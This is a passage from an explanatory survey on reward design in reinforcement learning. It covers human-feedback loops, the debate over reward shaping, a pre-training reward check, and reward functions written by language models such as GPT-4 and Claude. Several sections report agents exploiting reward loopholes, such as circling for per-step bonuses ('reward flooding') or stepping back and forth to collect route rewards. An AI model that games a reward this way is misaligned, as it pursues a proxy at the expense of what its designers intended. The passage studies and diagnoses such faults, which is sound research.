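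This generosity causes loops. If a person praises most of what an agent does, there is probably some route back to its starting point that earns more praise than blame, and a far-sighted agent can repeat it forever. Knox and Stone call such a route a positive circuit. For each MountainCar trainer, they built a model that predicts how much reward that person would give for any action, then trained new agents to maximize the predicted reward. At γ = 1, the agents for all 19 trainers ended up never reaching the goal within the 400-step limit, which is the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, the same happened for 18 of the 19.

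However, those people had originally taught an agent that considered only its immediate reward, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently. In a second experiment, online workers taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each worker trained a robot with one of five discount factors, from 0 to 1.

The trainers did adapt. At γ = 0, all of them gave mostly reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave mostly punishment. One trainer at γ = 0.9 remarked that the robot seemed to respond only to the punishment key. But this did not prevent loops, and success fell as γ rose. Of the 42 models of trainers' feedback, 35 (83%) contained at least one positive circuit, including half of the models from trainers who gave mostly punishment.

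One remedy is to set γ to 0, so that the agent takes the action it expects the trainer to like best. The agent then has no incentive to loop, but the trainer has to teach the right move in every cell. Another remedy is to send the agent back to the start when it reaches the goal and let it keep collecting reward, so that finishing no longer ends the praise.

With the second remedy, agents at γ = 0.99 learned the route about as well as short-sighted ones and also seemed to learn where the goal was. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 agents that had learned the task at γ = 0.99 still reached the goal, while none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did.

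These agents recalculated the value of every cell many times between moves, which is impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone tested agents that mostly updated the values of nearby cells, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. The researchers suspect that early praise made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones.

People may give this kind of feedback because they mean it as information. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) compares two ideas of how a teacher expects feedback to work. Suppose a teacher training an agent to walk along the corridor gives 1 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. A learner that maximizes total reward gains 0.5 each time it steps right and then left, so without discounting it does best to repeat this forever. A learner that treats the feedback as comments on its actions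 understands that right is correct and left is wrong, and it walks to the goal.

Ho and colleagues designed a virtual animal-training task in which the two ideas predict different feedback. In one experiment, people judged isolated actions, and in the other they taught an animal that learned over time. Both experiments supported the idea that people use feedback to comment on actions. The title of a longer paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) states the conclusion: *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*.

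If that is right, the agent should treat a person's feedback as evidence of what the person wants. Booth and colleagues see a similar case for inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer intended. Such a method might not apply P25's 0.3 literally in a layout that P25 never considered.

### The dispute over whether to shape at all

Some experts conclude that designers should not shape rewards. In their standard textbook, which Booth and colleagues quote, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give similar advice in their AI textbook. Knox is blunter: "in general, don't shape rewards."

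One argument for this advice is that a reward for following a particular method is only as good as the designer's knowledge of that method. In an example from Knox, a designer subtracts 1 for every move that doesn't lead towards the goal. The best policy is correct if the designer identified the right moves. If the goal later moves, or the designer was wrong about the route, the reward still favours the old directions. Subtracting 1 for every step until the agent arrives avoids this and lets the agent find a better route than the designer knew.

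The main argument for shaping is that agents can't learn some tasks from sparse rewards alone. The Pokémon agents, for example, hardly left the first town without a reward for exploring. Booth and colleagues say this is why practitioners rarely use sparse rewards. They also point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule by adding an exploration bonus in an algorithm called Dyna-Q+. The bonus is proportional to √τ, where τ is the number of time steps since the agent last tried a given action in a given state.

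The two sides disagree less than it seems. Knox says that Sutton and Barto would put a designer's knowledge into the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. Wiewiora proved that, for learners that keep their value estimates in a table, suitable initial estimates have the same effect as potential-based shaping. The textbook advice therefore allows hints that don't change the task.

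The food-and-water experiments give each side some support. Of the 107 rewards that participants wrote, the task's own reward was best with the A2C and PPO algorithms, but a different reward was best with DDQN and Q-learning.

One result from the larger set of 5,196 favours the textbook advice. With the standard settings, the top-ranked reward gave 0.5 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and −0.05 whenever it was. This reward ignores thirst, so it gives no hint about drinking. It is just the task's own reward, scaled down and shifted slightly lower, and neither change affects which policy is best when episodes have a fixed length. The researchers retested it under other settings, 1,000 times each, against the reward that had ranked first under those settings. The table gives the average number of steps per episode without hunger during training.

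| Changed setting | Reward based on hunger alone | Reward that ranked first in that setting |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 54 | 44 |
| γ = 0.5 | 50 | 49 |
| Learning rate of 0.25 | 27 | 38 |

At the other two discount factors, the reward without a hint did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first. With the higher learning rate, it did clearly worse. But agents can learn this task without shaping, so these comparisons provide little evidence about tasks where an agent might never succeed on its own.

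A designer who needs to shape can at least keep the hint small. A 2009 study by Singh, Lewis and Barto found that, for a version of this task that never ends, the best reward was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Drinking therefore raises a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step, compared with 1.3 under P25's rewards. Because −0.01 is still negative, the agent can't build up a positive return by standing at the water.

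### Checking a reward before training

Trial and error is slow partly because each attempt requires training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that works before training, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person who knows the task compares pairs of example runs and says which is better. The designer calculates the return of each run under the proposed reward and counts how often the run with the higher return is the one the person preferred. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

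(pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

This is Kendall's tau again, now measuring agreement between a person and a reward function, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the runs in each pair have the same starting conditions and the potential still cancels when an episode ends.

In the earlier self-driving example, the four outcomes are arriving safely, staying parked, crashing, and driving with a 10% risk of a crash. Most people would prefer staying parked to driving at that risk, but staying parked has the lower return. The ranking by preference and the ranking by return agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

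The coefficient counts all pairs equally, even though the single disagreement in this example could lead an agent to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash. With 12 runs there are 66 pairs, and one disagreement would lower the coefficient only to 0.97. A designer should therefore also look at which pairs disagree. The check can't reveal a loophole that none of the example runs exploits, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting runs that differ widely, such as those of agents partly trained on different rewards.

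They tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners on the 4 × 4 food-and-water task. Participants saw 12 runs in order of quality and repeatedly chose between two reward functions. Without the coefficient, they picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% when they also had a chart of the disagreements. Participants also rated the work as less demanding.

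Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All participants could see the returns of pairs of example runs and which run an expert preferred, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

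The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny and individual results varied widely. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, as it would if one person's agent landed every time and the other four never did. People who saw the coefficient reported a workload about 30% lower, but they changed their weights nearly as often as those who didn't see it (44 times on average, compared with 50).

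The coefficient is also reliable only with enough comparisons. In the food-and-water task, scores based on 12 runs closely matched scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested the coefficient in a realistic racing game, using up to 400 comparisons, and found that it predicted which rewards would produce better drivers only when there were enough comparisons. The project's main experiments had collected at most 40, probably too few for the coefficient to have helped much.

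A designer who has collected hundreds of comparisons could use them to train the reward function directly. Muslimani and colleagues developed a smooth version of the coefficient for this, because a learning algorithm can't easily improve a simple count of agreements. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, rewards learned this way did at least as well as rewards learned from the same kind of comparisons by the usual method. In Gran Turismo 7, they also captured differences in driving style better.

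## Reward functions written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of the trial and error in reward design. The model receives a description of the task and of the quantities a reward can use, such as positions and speeds, and writes a reward function as code. A standard algorithm trains an agent on that reward. The model then receives a summary of the results and revises its code, and the cycle repeats.

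### Eureka and the search over many candidates

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to design rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks, 20 of which involve handling objects with two robot hands. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and wrote 16 reward functions at a time, since a single attempt might not run or might work badly. The system trained an agent on each function, scored the agents by the task metric, and gave GPT-4 the best function to improve. It ran five searches of five rounds each for every task, enough to try 400 functions.

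GPT-4 also received figures showing how each part of the reward changed during training. If a penalty stays at the same level, for example, the agent is probably not learning to reduce it, which the final score alone would not show. Without these figures, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by the benchmarks' researchers on 24 of the 29 tasks (83%). The training settings favoured the human rewards, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings to suit those rewards. But the search could discard hundreds of failures, and the effort behind the human rewards is unknown. GPT-4's first attempts did worse on average than the human rewards. Revision helped more than extra first attempts, since two rounds of 16 functions produced better results than one round of 32.

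This method requires a task metric that a program can calculate. The metric protects against loops, because an agent that circles for a bonus gets a low score and the search drops its reward function. This doesn't help if the metric itself is faulty. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the metric with a person's written comments when they taught a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting agent to the one produced using the metric, although it ran a little slower.

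### Rewards from a single request

Eureka needs fast simulators to test so many candidates. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines a procedure that makes only one to four requests to a language model. The paper tests it on nine MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent moves through small rooms and sees only nearby cells, and on four control tasks with simulated robots. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the rewards.

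In the one-shot version, an agent trained for 3,000 episodes on the model's first reward function. In the refined version, the model could first revise its function up to three times, each time after a 500-episode trial. The table gives average success rates over ten runs, each with its own reward function.

| Grid task | No shaping | One-shot reward | Refined reward | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
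| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key and door, small grid | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Key, door and box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in a wall of lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

On the other three grid tasks, success stayed below 8% whatever the reward.

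Shaping helped most when agents rarely succeeded without it and the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key. Where agents already did fairly well, the one-shot rewards made them worse. On the lava task, they cut success from 64% to 38%. That drop is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Refinement recovered only part of the loss.

The average of 58.3% on the large key-and-door grid is misleading. The standard deviation was 47 percentage points, so most runs must have ended with an agent that almost always succeeded or almost always failed. The researchers trained agents on five of the reward functions, using the same five random seeds for each, and estimated that the choice of function accounted for 96% of the variation, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. A designer who gets a bad function is therefore unlikely to fix the problem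 by training again.

### Reward flooding and misread interfaces

The researchers read the generated code and found two main kinds of fault. They call the first "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for the large key-and-door grid gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

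An agent can earn more by circling than by reaching the goal. These experiments used γ = 0.99, so a reward of 0.02 on every step adds up to a discounted total of about 2 over a long episode. If a third of the steps are turns, which earn nothing, circling still earns about 1.3, while MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal.

Another function for the same task gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door. But it also gave 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding it indefinitely was worth about 1, as much as reaching the goal. In a 500-episode trial, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The language model removed the per-step bonus and added rewards for exploring, then removed the continuing exploration rewards. After full training on the final version, the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

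The second kind of fault occurs when the model misreads the program that runs the task. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left and 2 for moving forward, but some functions treated the numbers as compass directions. Others used information that the program did not supply. When the researchers gave the model a complete description of the actions and available information, automatic checks found no such errors in the functions used for the first and final training runs. There were also a few functions with bonuses too small to help, although these cases were hard to distinguish from ordinary learning failures.

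### A warning with false alarms

The refined version warns of reward flooding if the average return in a trial exceeds 0.5 while the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. The circling agent triggers this warning, but so might an agent that is learning well. If picking up the key and opening the door each give a one-time bonus of 0.3, an agent that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal has a return of about 0.6. The warning then prompts the model to rewrite a useful reward.

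This may have happened in the corridor task. When the researchers switched the warning off, average success there rose from 71% to 100%, while success on the large key-and-door grid barely changed. These averages come from only three runs each, and results on the corridor task were unstable. Repeating the original procedure on that task with five runs gave 55%, compared with 87% in the table.

The warning failed on two of the control tasks, in which simulated robots run or hop. These tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even though returns were in the hundreds or thousands. The warning appeared after every trial, and the model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. On Hopper, the refined version reached a return of 525, compared with 882 for an agent trained on the task's own reward for the same total number of episodes.

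The researchers replaced the warning on these tasks with a check for falling or stagnant returns. This stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents. The other two control tasks involve reaching for a target, so they do have a definition of success. Shaping helped on both. One-shot rewards raised success from 65% to 77% on one, and refined rewards raised it from 6.5% to 12.8% on the other.

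### How much the revisions contribute

The refined version gave the model its previous code and scores, a fixed list of common faults to avoid, and warnings about the particular reward it had written. The researchers removed these aids in stages.

| Help given when revising | Key and door, large grid | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Code, scores and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
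| Code, scores, fixed list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list recovered much of the gain, especially on the corridor task. The specific warnings may have helped further, but the differences between the last two rows were not statistically significant. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because agents without shaping still succeeded only 4.7% and 12.9% of the time when they trained for as many episodes as the refined version.

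In a stricter test, the one-shot and refined versions received the same list of faults and the same complete task description. Each pair of runs also started from the same reward function, so only the revisions differed. The researchers repeated the test with two larger models.

| Model | Key and door: one-shot | Key and door: refined | Corridor: one-shot | Corridor: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
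| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% | 94.6% | 52.1% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 99.9% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 99.6% | 62.7% | 77.9% |

Five of the six averages rose, but none of the differences was significant after correction for six comparisons. The test had little power to detect an improvement. With Claude Opus 5 on the corridor task, revision improved four of the ten runs and left the other six unchanged. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, and the correction multiplies that probability by six, to 0.75, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether revision helps once the instructions are good.

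Better instructions may account for part of the original gain. With the complete description and list, Haiku's one-shot rewards did about 21 percentage points better on both tasks than in the first experiment.

A small search in the style of Eureka also did as well as the refined version. The model wrote two functions, the researchers kept the better one, and the model revised it twice using scores but no specific warnings. The search averaged success rates of 98.4% and 61.7%, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the refined version with Haiku, using the same numbers of requests and episodes. Neither difference was significant.

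### Using a model's judgments as a potential

None of these procedures requires the generated reward to preserve the optimal policy. Several projects in 2026 instead had a model estimate how much progress an agent had made, then used that estimate as a potential. If the shaping meets the conditions of Ng and colleagues' theorem, a wrong estimate can slow learning but can't change which policy is optimal.

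Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, applied this to seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or a microwave. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, compared pairs of images from training and chose the one closer to the goal. A smaller network learned from these choices to score every image. Müller and Kudenko used that score as the potential and kept it below 0.9. The potential drops to zero when an episode ends, so this limit ensures that the reward of 1 for finishing at the goal still leaves a positive total.

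The vision-language models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Their choices were right between 48% and 75% of the time, depending on the task, while always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time. One of the models chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, whatever the images showed.

Even so, agents with the learned potential did better than agents with only the sparse reward on all seven tasks, although the improvement was slight on the two where the model did no better than guessing. An earlier method that adds the learned score directly to the reward did worse. It helped on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, where it could lead agents to settle on poor policies. Each comparison used five training runs per method.

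Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with simulated judgments of known accuracy on the door-opening task. Clear gains began at an accuracy of about 60%. Judgments that were mostly wrong slowed early learning, but agents learned to open the door even when every judgment was wrong.

A second project, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), offers a proof about shaping but doesn't measure its effects. In its system, a language model divides a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress towards the current one from 0 to 1. The paper argues that using this rating as a potential preserves the optimal policy, however inaccurate the ratings are. But the added rewards don't always cancel when the subgoal changes.

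Suppose the agent picks up a key, which completes its first subgoal with a rating of 1. Its rating for the next subgoal, opening a door, is 0.2. When the agent arrives in the new state, the formula adds the old subgoal's rating of 1. On the next step, it subtracts the new subgoal's 0.2, so without discounting the agent keeps 0.8. The designer can prevent this by using the new subgoal's rating for the arrival too. The system also replans at regular intervals, so the subgoal can change many times in one episode.

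The paper checks its result on a task with three states, where the optimal policy returns 0.9. With a potential of 0 in the final state and 1 in every other state, shaping should lower this return by exactly 1, to −0.1. The paper reports 0.71 because it sets the potential to 1 in the final state too. The optimal policy happened not to change here, but the check did not meet the theorem's condition on endings.

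Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a key-and-door grid, but they turned shaping off because rating every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. Over three runs each, agents given only the subgoals succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 28.1% for ordinary agents. The completion checker never matched the model's wording, so agents stayed on the first subgoal throughout.

### Keeping credit for partial progress

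Some researchers don't want the added rewards to cancel completely.

*ARMS* (Abboud and Gal, 2026) replaces the task's reward with one learned by a network, which is trained to give higher rewards to stretches of behaviour that earned more of the task's own reward. The method does not need a language model. The learned reward does not have the potential-based form, and some of the agents ended up in a loop.

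A team of agents had to keep reaching new destinations on a map without blocking one another. Each agent earned 0.01 for every step onto a cell of its planned route and lost nothing for stepping back, much as in the bicycle example. Agents learned to move back and forth, collecting this reward about half the time. In one comparison with 16 agents, those with the learned reward earned 78% more of the original reward during training than those without it. But after training, the whole team reached only about one destination in every two episodes of 256 steps.

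More random exploration raised this to about eight destinations per episode. For a team of 32, it raised the number from about three to 30, but it made little difference to a team of eight under one of the two learning algorithms. The published figures for destinations show that a reward learned automatically can inherit a loophole from the reward it imitates. They cover only agents with the learned reward, so they don't show whether it made the looping worse.

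Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, had a language model write a potential function as a program, then fitted its numbers to five demonstrations of a robot task. They point out that a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same total shaping reward as one that never picks it up. They therefore added milestones that preserve credit for partial progress, and state that the optimal policy remains unchanged.

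In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) deliberately give up that guarantee. A language model judges which of a task's milestones an agent has reached, and the agent gains or loses reward when this judgment changes. The method discounts later changes more heavily than potential-based shaping would. If each step halves the weight of a change, an agent that gains 1 for reaching a milestone and loses it on the next step is penalized only 0.5, so it keeps 0.5.

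The researchers trained three small language models as agents in two text-based environments. In all six combinations of model and environment, the success rate was 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with GRPO using only the final outcome. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the model's judgments, because the new method also gave separate credit to each step and took its milestones from a successful expert run of each task.

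### Comparison with human designers

In the grid experiments, language models sometimes avoided human designers' errors and sometimes repeated them. In the main experiment on the corridor task, the refined rewards produced three times the success rate of the human-written reward, although later runs were less successful. On the lava task, the one-shot rewards did far more harm than the human-written reward, which did almost none. In the four connected rooms, every kind of shaping lowered the average success rate, and the human-written reward lowered it most.

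These results don't show whether people or language models make more errors when designing rewards. Booth and colleagues counted the faulty rewards that people submitted, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* doesn't report how often each fault occurred in generated rewards, and it doesn't compare people and models on the same design task.

Most of the rewards GPT-4 wrote in Eureka were only weakly correlated with human-written ones on the nine tasks where Ma and colleagues compared them, and a few that performed much better were negatively correlated. The researchers also started the search from a human-written reward on several of the two-handed tasks. On each of them, this produced better agents than either the human reward or the ordinary search, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.
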